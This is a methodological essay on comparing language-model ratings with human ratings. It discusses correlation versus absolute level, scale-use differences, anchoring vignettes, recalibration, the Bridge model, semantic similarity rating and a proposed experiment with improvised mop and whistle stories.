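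A high correlation over so few conditions is also weak evidence. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how five models and two samples of people judged a physician who either stayed silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The four average ratings of the physician's moral character from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, correlated at 0.92 with people's. Yet the model rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08 out of 6, so its ratings lack a contrast central to the study. If two sets of four values are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so one of 0.92 or more would occur about 1 time in 25.

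### Room to explain a mismatch

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler make the related argument that a close fit between a theory and the data is not persuasive by itself. Readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude them, and whether those results were likely in the first place. In their later *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, they accept Kepler's work as good practice because it was clear how his theory limited what astronomers could observe.

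One claim is that GPT-4 judges the stories as people do, and that any gap in level comes from how it uses the scale. This claim does badly by this standard because it is compatible with any level, so only a mismatch in the pattern can count against it.

Meehl would probably have been more forgiving. He points out that a theory predicts nothing without auxiliary assumptions, such as that an instrument measures what it should. If a prediction fails, either the theory or an assumption could be wrong. If a precise numerical prediction succeeds, the result supports both, because two errors are unlikely to cancel out exactly. Here, the auxiliary assumption is that the model and the people use the scale in the same way. Matching levels would therefore be evidence of both similar judgement and similar scale use, while a mismatch could come from a difference in either.

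Some invented numbers show how a matching level can be stronger evidence for humanlike judgement than a mismatch is against it. Suppose that half of raters with humanlike judgement would match the human level, while the other half use the scale differently, and that a rater who merely counts flaws has a 1 in 6 chance of matching it. A match is then three times as likely from a rater with humanlike judgement as from a flaw counter. A mismatch is only about 1.7 times as likely from the flaw counter (5/6 versus 1/2), so it is fairly weak evidence against humanlike judgement.

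The coincidence that Meehl thought strange is also less strange for ratings. Ben and Cleo showed in the threshold model that a single shift in judgement and an equal shift in the thresholds cancel out for every item at once. One coincidence may therefore be enough to make all the means match, whether there are four or forty.

### Matching a level without matching a judgement

One argument against giving priority to levels is that researchers can easily match them. They may be able to do this by choosing different warm-up answers, and they can certainly do it by rescaling the model's ratings. For the five scenarios in the first section, doubling each of the model's ratings and subtracting 8 gives exactly the human ratings.

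In general, a researcher can fit the straight line that best converts a model's ratings into human ones. The average converted rating then always equals the human average, and the remaining error is

mean squared difference after fitting = (human SD)² × (1 − r²)

The right side of the equation depends only on the spread of the human ratings and the correlation. If a researcher has fitted the line to the same items, matching levels therefore add no evidence beyond the matching pattern.

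Trying several prompts has a similar effect. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites research in which even formatting instructions changed a model's output dramatically. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts, and each independently has a 1 in 6 chance of putting the model's mean close to the human mean by luck. The chance that at least one comes close is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. If the researcher reports only that prompt, the match will look like a successful prediction.

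A model's training data may also include the published human ratings, and a model that reproduces them will match both their levels and their pattern. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by using survey data on family values from 32 countries that appeared only after the training data of its two models ended. The human answers to 36 questions averaged 2.86 across countries, while GPT-4.1's predictions averaged 2.94 and Llama-3.3-70B's 2.83. But their correlations with the countries' averages were only 0.60 and 0.50, so the level matched much better than the pattern, as it did for GPT-4o's humour ratings of Singapore English.

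### Right averages, wrong relations

Even if a model matches the mean of every item, its answers may not correlate with each other the way people's answers do. Suppose half of a company's employees answer 5 to both "I like my work" and "I work hard", and the other half answer 1 to both. The mean is 3 for each item. A computer could reproduce both means by picking 1 or 5 at random for each answer, but the simulated employees who liked their work would be no more likely to work hard than those who didn't.

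Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested for such errors in their study of simulated Lithuanian employees. They scored each model on six aspects of the data, including the correlations between answers and the differences between groups of employees. The best model scored 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a statistical formula that used other employees' answers and no language model, and 0.89 for the real answers of the 100 people the models were imitating. A simple classifier could almost always tell the models' questionnaires from the human ones.

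Some of the errors would mislead a researcher studying causes. The original survey examined whether employees' attitudes to change affect their performance indirectly, by making them more or less engaged in their work. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also checked seven indirect effects that the human data did not show, and four were statistically significant in the models' answers. Comparing averages would not have revealed these false effects. The models did tend to get the direction of real relationships right, so here too the pattern was the easier part to match.

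Wu and Dreher found a similar problem with motives. In the first of their human samples, reporting the fraud raised the physician's rating for moral character by 1.23 points on average, and it raised all five models' ratings too. But people's ratings of how much the physician wanted to help others were almost unchanged (−0.01 points), while the models' ratings of that motive rose by 0.65 to 3.52 points. A researcher who asked only about character would have missed this difference.

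### Where the level hardly matters

When a theory can't predict exact numbers, Meehl recommends predicting ranges, orders or the shape of a curve. Some theories concern only relative differences, and for those a gap in level is not a failure.

In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate how strongly each of 71 colours is associated with each of 70 concepts, such as "apple" and "justice". They used the Pearson correlation with human ratings as their main measure because earlier research had shown that the meaning people see in a colour depends largely on relative differences in association.

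Suppose a chart uses red and yellow for apples and bananas. A designer can add the ratings for red with apple and yellow with banana, then subtract the ratings for the opposite pairing. If GPT-4 rated every colour 0.2 higher for "apple", the extra 0.2 would appear in both sums and cancel out, so the designer would choose the same colours.

The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings averaged 0.71 across concepts but ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. Two random halves of the human sample agreed much better, with an average correlation of 0.93 after a standard correction for their smaller size. GPT-4 is an old model, but people could easily interpret colour palettes based on ratings from its model family, and some of these palettes worked better than ones based on human ratings. The pattern of ratings was good enough for designing palettes, which didn't depend on the level of the ratings.

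Human levels also vary, so a model may have no single level to match. When Dillion and colleagues split their American sample in half at random, the two halves' average ratings of a moral scenario differed by 0.23 points on a scale from −4 to +4. Wu and Dreher's two samples differed by 0.34 points on a six-point scale in how far they thought the physician acted out of duty. The samples differed in age, recruitment and the way the story was told, so we can't tell what caused the gap. But a model that matched one sample exactly would have been a third of a point away from the other. (Without measurement invariance, even this gap would be hard to interpret.)

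### Patterns depend on the scale too

Differences in scale use mostly preserve the order of items, but they can change the relative sizes of the gaps between them. This matters for interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, an accidental history might lower the rating of a whistle more than the rating of a mop. In 1978 the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus pointed out that stretching or squeezing parts of the scale can create or remove an interaction, unless the effect changes direction.

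The end of the scale can do this by itself. Imagine two raters who make identical judgements but convert them to different numbers. Both think that an accidental history makes each object two points worse. The generous rater's judgements convert to 8 for the mop without that history and 6 with it, and to 5 and 3 for the whistle, but the scale stops at 7, so the 8 becomes a 7. The strict rater's judgements convert to numbers two points lower, which are 6 and 4 for the mop and 3 and 1 for the whistle.

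| Rater | Mop: intact, accidental | Drop | Whistle: intact, accidental | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 7, 6 | 1 | 5, 3 | 2 |
| Strict | 6, 4 | 2 | 3, 1 | 2 |

History matters twice as much for whistles as for mops in the generous rater's numbers, and equally for both in the strict rater's. Yet the raters agree about everything and rank the four stories in the same order.

Suppose instead that an accidental history had lowered the mop's rating and raised the whistle's. No adjustment that keeps higher judgements at higher ratings could turn the rise into a fall. (Averages are slightly less safe, since a difference in variability can also reverse their order.)

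Both situations occur in Wu and Dreher's data. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave exactly the same ratings for acting out of duty every time the physician reported the fraud to the hospital or the regulator, so any difference above that point was lost. Wu and Dreher warn that such bunching can distort the relations between ratings. But the end of the scale can't easily explain another difference they found. When the physician reported the fraud, people's ratings of the physician's desire to harm a colleague rose by 0.66 points, while those from three of the five models fell slightly. Wu and Dreher conclude that most of the disagreement about motives would remain after rescaling, which seems right where the ratings moved in opposite directions.

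### Changing the items

A stricter test of a pattern is to change the items and check whether the model's ratings change as people's do. Schröder and colleagues (2025) took 30 scenarios from the 2023 study in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. They changed the meaning of each scenario by altering a few words, so that rescuing an injured kitten from a tree, for instance, became rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. Some of the 374 Americans in the final sample rated the original scenarios and the rest rated the new ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

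| Rater | Average change per scenario |
|---|---|
| People | 2.20 |
| Centaur | 1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 |

(Centaur is a version of the Llama model with further training on data from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues sometimes shorten GPT-4o-mini to "GPT-4", which is a different model.)

GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original scenarios and 0.53 on the reworded ones. The 0.99 showed very little, because people had rated almost every original scenario as clearly good or clearly bad, with average ratings below about −2 or above about +2. Ratings of +3 for every good act and −3 for every bad one would also have correlated with people's at about 0.99.

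Rating everything higher or lower can't explain why GPT-4o-mini's ratings changed so little, because a constant shift cancels out when we subtract one rating from another. Its ratings were often close to +4 or −4, so the ends of the scale might have hidden some changes, but not all of them. For example, people gave an average of +2.60 to working on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini gave +3.86 and +3.81.

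Dillion and colleagues object that many of the reworded scenarios made little sense, so people's ratings of them were a poor standard. When they asked people how confusing the scenarios were, the average rating was 2.70 for Schröder's reworded versions and 1.45 for the originals. They then reworded 72 scenarios themselves, changing details that usually matter in moral judgement, such as how much harm an act caused and whether it was intentional. On these, four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95. The models' average error was 0.08 points larger than on the original versions, a difference that chance could explain. The four included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the better result was not simply due to newer models such as GPT-5.

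This is good evidence that models can follow coherent changes in meaning. The explanation for the earlier failure is less certain. On Schröder's scenarios, the models' errors were 1.08 points larger for the reworded versions. After Dillion and colleagues adjusted for confusion and for how much people disagreed, the gap fell to 0.44 points and was no longer significant. But with only 30 pairs, the confidence interval ran from −0.21 to 1.08, so the full gap might still be there. Confusion also may not explain the failure on every scenario, since the one about releasing rightfully convicted prisoners is not very confusing.

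### From weakest to strongest

The table ranks five results by how much they show about whether a model judges as people do, assuming each is based on a similar number of items.

| Result | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| The same order | Luck, if there are few items, or a simple rule such as counting flaws |
| The same relative sizes | A more detailed rule, or uneven scale use that happens to hide a difference |
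| The same levels after fitting | Anything that produces the right relative sizes, unless the researcher tests the fitted line on other items |
| The same levels, predicted without fitting | Published ratings in the training data, or a difference in judgement that a difference in scale use happens to cancel |
| The same response to new changes in the items | A rule that covers the changes the researcher thought of but fails on others |

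A matching pattern can be stronger evidence than matching levels, depending on the items. Correctly ordering 200 items that people rate almost alike is better evidence than matching four mean ratings. A new change to an item is a strong test only if simple rules get the answer wrong, as with the two groups of prisoners, where most of the words stay the same but the right answer is very different.

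GPT-4's five differences in the second mop experiment belong in the top row. Its results in the first experiment come close to the second row, since most of its drops were about the same size as people's. They don't belong in the bottom row, because the stories had been in print since 2004 and GPT-4's training data may have included them. Musker and Pavlick could have tested GPT-4 more severely by inventing new flaws, asking people how many points each should lower the rating, and only then showing the stories to the model.

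## How can human and model rating levels be made comparable?

If a model rates everything higher than people do, a researcher can convert its ratings afterwards, using items that both have rated, or change how they ask for ratings. Both approaches can make the levels match, but what a match proves depends on the assumptions needed to get it.

### Anchoring vignettes

In 2002, a survey for the World Health Organization asked people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Answers ran from "No say at all" to "Unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican ones, even though Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party and nothing like that had happened in China.

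*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) addresses the problem that people may use the same scale differently. Respondents rated how much say they had in government, and also rated five imaginary people, described in short vignettes, on the same scale. Alison, for example, lacks clean water, but she and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and seems likely to win. Moses also lacks clean water, but he can't vote and thinks nobody in the government cares. Because Alison's amount of say is the same whoever reads about her, the method attributes differences in her ratings to how respondents use the scale, apart from random error.

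The simplest correction needs no statistical model. The researcher records where each respondent's self-rating falls among their ratings of the vignettes, such as below Moses, level with Moses, or between Moses and the character rated just above him. Five vignettes give 11 possible positions. On the corrected scale, the Mexican respondents had more say than the Chinese respondents, 40% of whom had rated themselves below Moses.

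Unlike political say, eyesight can be measured independently. According to *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, people in China rated their own eyesight higher than people in Slovakia did, but did worse on an eye chart test. Correcting the ratings with vignettes gave the same ranking as the eye chart.

The method relies on two assumptions:

- Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes.
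- Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of whatever the question measures, apart from random error.

Researchers can test these assumptions. In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues asked people to describe and rate their own health, then later showed them vignettes based on their own descriptions. People who use the scale consistently should rate the vignette the same as they rated themselves. But in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015) note that many of the vignettes already in use had not been formally checked.

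No published study appears to have tried anchoring vignettes with language models, but they would be easy to add to an experiment like Musker and Pavlick's. People and the model would rate a few anchor stories as well as the stories about mops, and the researcher would compare where each rater places the mop stories among the anchors.

Response consistency seems a fairly safe assumption here, because the model would be rating one kind of story throughout. Vignette equivalence is much less safe, because a model that judges every improvised mop more convincing than people do will probably overrate the anchor stories too. The correction will then mistake a real difference in judgement for a difference in scale use and remove it. Anchors that describe plain facts, such as how much of the water the object soaked up, would reduce this risk.

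If the ratings match after the correction, the model places the stories where people do relative to the anchors. A match doesn't show that the model's 6 means the same as a person's 6, because the correction works even when the two differ.

The guide also recommends spreading the vignettes evenly over the range of likely answers, because extreme ones are useless. Its example of an extreme vignette is a question about the mobility of someone who can run 500 miles in a day. It recommends asking for people's own ratings first and then showing the vignettes in random order, because vignettes shown first would influence the ratings, much as warm-up examples do. With a model, a researcher can avoid this problem by putting each item in a separate prompt.

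### Recalibration on a small human sample

For two vignettes, King and colleagues give a simplified formula that ignores random error:

position = (rating − lower anchor) / (upper anchor − lower anchor)

In the five-scenario example, the best and worst scenarios can serve as the anchors. People rated them 6 and 2, and the model rated them 7 and 5. People gave the second-best scenario a 5, so its position is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. The model gave it 6.5, so its position is (6.5 − 5)/(7 − 5), which is also 0.75.

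The same arithmetic gives the conversion rule from the previous section. It has to turn 7 into 6 and 5 into 2, so

human rating = 2 × model rating − 8

A straight line fits any two points, so this rule can be tested only on the three scenarios that aren't anchors. The model rated them 6.5, 6 and 5.5, which convert to 5, 4 and 3, the same ratings people gave. If the model had rated the middle scenario 6.5 instead, the converted rating would be 5, one point above the human rating, and no straight line through the anchors could remove that error.

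A conversion rule based on two anchors is fragile. If the model had rated the top anchor 6.8 instead of 7, the multiplier would rise from 2 to about 2.2, and the second-best scenario would convert to 5.33 instead of 5. Doubling the model's ratings also doubles any random error in them. A model rating of 4 would convert to 0, which isn't on the scale. And if the model had given a 7 to two scenarios that people rate 5 and 6, no rule could convert them to different ratings.

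Using more anchors reduces the effect of random error, but the researcher then has to choose which line to fit. Ordinary regression gives the smallest mean squared error but narrows the spread of the converted ratings. If human and model ratings have a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation of the converted ratings will be only 70% of that of the human ratings. The researcher can instead choose the line that matches the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings. At the same correlation, this raises the mean squared error from 0.51 to 0.60 times the variance of the human ratings.

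A good match on items left out of the fitting shows that the rule predicts human ratings of similar items, but the rule may not work elsewhere. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, argue that such a check holds only for a particular kind of question, model version, prompt, population and time. A correction can also improve results overall while making them worse for some groups. They cite work by Krsteski and colleagues in which a single correction for the whole population cut the bias for non-Hispanic White respondents by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%.

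### Bridge

A straight line treats ratings as ordinary numbers. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, instead use a version of the threshold model, which they call Bridge. People and the model have separate thresholds, and one equation links their judgements:

Zˡ = β · Zʰ + γ · X

Zʰ is the strength of people's judgement of a text and Zˡ is the strength of the model's. β allows the model's judgements to be more or less spread out than people's. X stands for measurable features of the text, such as its length, and γ is how far each feature moves the model's judgement away from people's.

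Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0, so the two judgements are equal, but the top threshold is 1 for the model and 2 for people. For a text with a strength of 1.5, the model gives the top rating 62% of the time and people give it 38% of the time. (Bridge uses a logistic curve, which differs slightly from the bell curve in the earlier formula.) Once Bridge has estimated both sets of thresholds, it can predict the human rate of 38% from the model's answers.

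To fit Bridge, the researcher needs the probability that the model gives each rating, either from its token probabilities or from many repeated answers. Bridge then finds the thresholds and judgements that best reproduce those probabilities, and uses a sample of human ratings to estimate the human thresholds, β and γ. The source of the probabilities matters because, according to research cited in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the probabilities of a chatbot's first token often don't match the answer it goes on to write.

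Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six models. The human data were five-point ratings of about 2,780 answers from the BigGen Bench test, and choices between two answers to each of 5,000 questions from the website Chatbot Arena. Fitted on 20 to 320 human labels and without using X, Bridge predicted new human ratings and choices more accurately on average than the models' raw answers did, and its probabilities were closer to how often people gave each answer. Putting examples in the prompt instead worked poorly by comparison.

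With X included, all six models rated longer answers lower than people did, other things being equal. Earlier research had suggested that models favour long answers. On Chatbot Arena, people also valued creativity more than the models did. These are correlations, so they don't show that length or creativity caused the differences.

Bridge can't fully separate scale use from judgement, because its equation has no constant term. If a model thought slightly better of every text than people did, Bridge would put the whole difference down to thresholds. Successful predictions therefore show that the conversion works, but not that the model and people judge alike. Maia Polo and colleagues themselves urge caution about the estimates when the assumptions are wrong. (Their funding included a gift from OpenAI, which made three of the six models.)

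### Turning written answers into ratings

Another approach is to stop asking the model for a number. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) argue that models often produce unrealistic ratings because researchers ask for the ratings directly. Their alternative, semantic similarity rating, has four steps:

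1. A prompt describes a consumer, including details such as age and income, and shows a product idea. The model writes a short answer about how likely that consumer would be to buy the product.
2. An embedding model, a program that represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, converts the answer into such a list.
3. The embedding model does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale from 1 to 5.
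4. The researcher measures how similar the answer's list is to each of the others, and turns the five similarities into probabilities for the five ratings.

The similarities tend to be close together, so the mean rating depends heavily on how they are converted to probabilities. Suppose they are 0.75, 0.77, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.79 for ratings 1 to 5. The answer is most similar to the statement for a 4, but if the probabilities were proportional to the similarities, the mean rating would be 3.04. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, first rescales the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and then uses a formula that favours the highest ones. With one of the settings in that study, the mean would be 3.89. The level also depends on the reference statements, which define the wording that represents each rating.

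Maier and colleagues tested the method on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Method | Share of attainable correlation | Similarity of distributions |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a number | about 80% | 0.26 |
| The model writes an answer and then rates it | 85% | 0.72 |
| Semantic similarity rating | 90% | 0.88 |

The share of attainable correlation is the correlation between the model's and people's average product ratings, divided by the correlation between two random halves of the human sample. The similarity of distributions measures how closely the model matched people in how often it gave each rating, with 1 meaning an exact match.

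People mostly answered 4 or 5, while models asked for a number mostly answered 3. Semantic similarity rating largely corrected this. However, the models' average ratings still varied much more between products than people's did, and the models rated unpopular products lower than people did.

Matching the average level of human ratings does not ensure that a model predicts preferences well. When Maier and colleagues left the consumer's details out of the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average ratings across the surveys had a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as people's. The distributions also matched very well, with a similarity of 0.91. But the model achieved only 50% of the attainable correlation, compared with 92% when the prompt included the details. Without them, it rated products favourably in general, as people did, but was much worse at predicting which ones people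 would prefer.

The paper comes from employees of PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products. Both companies could benefit from a cheap substitute for consumer surveys, so independent tests are especially valuable.

Vera Pichardo's study is one such test, though it too may have a commercial side, since it mentions "our production system". Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 survey answers, each meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5. Claude, GPT-4o and semantic similarity rating then each had to recover the intended rating from the text. (The models were rating written answers here, as in the middle row of the table above, and not products.)

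| Rater | Exactly as intended | Mean error | Variance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Semantic similarity rating | 50% | +0.08 | 0.87 |

The variance of Claude's errors was about a quarter of that for semantic similarity rating, but Claude's ratings were too low on average. GPT-4o's results were similar, so the cause can't simply be that Claude was rating its own writing. The small variance, which Vera Pichardo calls "compression", means that the models' errors were more consistent. The models were also more accurate. On 69 answers written by a person, Claude gave the intended rating 87% of the time, compared with 65% for semantic similarity rating.

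The case for semantic similarity rating is stronger for averages than for individual answers, because averaging reduces random error but not bias. If the errors were independent, its average should be closer to the intended one than Claude's once a researcher had about 15 answers.

Semantic similarity rating has a small overall bias because larger biases in opposite directions cancel out. On questions about how easy something was, it rated answers 1.02 points higher than Claude did on average. Claude was exactly right on 82% of those answers and never off by more than a point, so semantic similarity rating must have been at least 0.84 points too high. By the same reasoning, it was at least 0.40 points too low on questions about importance. Averaging more answers to either kind of question wouldn't fix this. These errors are measured against the ratings the answers were meant to express, which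 may differ from the ratings people would have given them.

If ratings produced by semantic similarity rating match human ratings, the match is evidence about the whole procedure, including the embedding model and the reference statements. It doesn't show that the language model uses a rating scale as people do, because the language model only writes a text answer, which the procedure then converts to a rating.

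### Choosing the scale

Scale length can also affect how well the levels match. In the January 2026 study of grading scales described earlier, Li and colleagues had their six models and 12 graduate students rate 150 items on each of three scales. The table shows the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement between the two groups' average ratings, and the average gap.

| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
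|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest overall on the 0–5 scale, but the differences were modest and depended on the task. The 0–10 scale was best for grading chatbot answers, and 0–100 was best for judging how similar two sentences are. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a shortage of possible answers can't explain the results. The poor overall result for 0–10 may partly reflect the small human sample. The six men agreed with each other less on that scale (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904), while the six women agreed about equally on both.

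A 0–5 scale is a reasonable starting point. A researcher who tries all three scales and keeps the one that best matches the human ratings needs to test it on new items, just as they would after trying several prompts.

A scale's labels can matter as much as its length. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a model answered survey questions as particular people in various European countries. Giving the ends of the scale verbal labels as well as numbers changed the model's answers to reversed items in a way that suggests it had been mixing up the two ends. The typical correlation with real people's answers within a country rose from 0.010 to 0.079, which is still very low. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that models consistently preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important", although the two mean nearly the same.

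Changing the response format does not always close the gap between human and model ratings. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a model's average answers were too low whether it could choose any number from 0 to 100 or only multiples of ten, though the distribution of answers changed shape.

### An experiment to separate scale use from judgement

None of these remedies can separate scale use from judgement, but an experiment that combined them could come much closer. A researcher could run one with new stories about improvised mops and whistles.

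The researcher would write 40 test stories and ten anchor stories. The anchors would describe plain facts, such as how much water the object soaked up, and range evenly from bad to good. The researcher would use five anchors to fit a line that converts model ratings into human ones, and the other five to test it.

Two separately recruited groups of people would rate everything after the same practice stories. The researcher would record their practice answers, which Musker and Pavlick didn't have for the original participants. The model would get the same instructions and practice stories, with the people's average answers filled in. Other versions of the prompt would keep the practice stories but make the answers one point lower, one point higher, or a mixture of the two. More groups of people would also see the low and high answers, because people may follow examples as closely as a model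 does.

The researcher would also run each version of the prompt in two ways. A fresh prompt contains one story and none of the model's earlier ratings. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses fresh prompts for survey questions, so that any consistency between answers can't come from the model reading its earlier ones. An accumulated prompt keeps the earlier ratings, as in Musker and Pavlick's experiment. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) makes a similar comparison, presenting 36 claims either all together or one at a time.

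The gap between the two main groups of people would be the standard for judging the model's gap from each group. If the groups' average ratings of a story typically differ by 0.3 points, a model that is 0.3 points from each group is about as close to them as they are to each other. This standard is lenient, because if the groups differed only by chance, a model that gave the exact average for the whole population would typically be only about 0.2 points from each.

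| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The model is as close to each group of people as they are to each other, whichever practice answers it saw | The levels match without correction |
| Low practice answers lower all the ratings, high ones raise them, and the differences between stories barely change | The practice answers help set the level, so a gap in level is weak evidence of a difference in judgement |
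| Practice answers have little effect, and the line works for both the other anchors and the test stories | The model uses the scale differently, or it judges everything more or less favourably than people do, including the anchors |
| The line works for the other anchors but not for some of the test stories | The model judges or reads those stories differently |
| The line fails for the other anchors | The model uses the scale unevenly, or it doesn't see the anchors as people do, so the levels can't be compared this way |
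| The gap appears only in accumulated prompts | The model's earlier ratings are affecting its later ones |

For example, suppose the line is again 2 × model rating − 8 and fits the other anchors. If people give a 3 to a mop that came about by accident and the model gives it a 6.5, the model's converted rating is 5. The two-point gap would be good evidence that how the mop came to exist affects the model's ratings less than people's.

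The mixed practice answers would help show what the model learns from its examples. If it only follows their average, its overall rating level should be about the same with mixed answers as with the people's own answers. If the mixed answers change how the model ranks the test stories, it may be learning a distorted standard from individual examples.

To choose between the two explanations in the third row of the table, the researcher could ask people and the model a question with a more definite answer, such as what percentage of the spill would be left on the floor. If their percentages agreed but their ratings differed, the more likely explanation would be that they use the scale differently. If the model expected less water to be left than people did, at least part of the gap in ratings would probably come from a difference in judgement.
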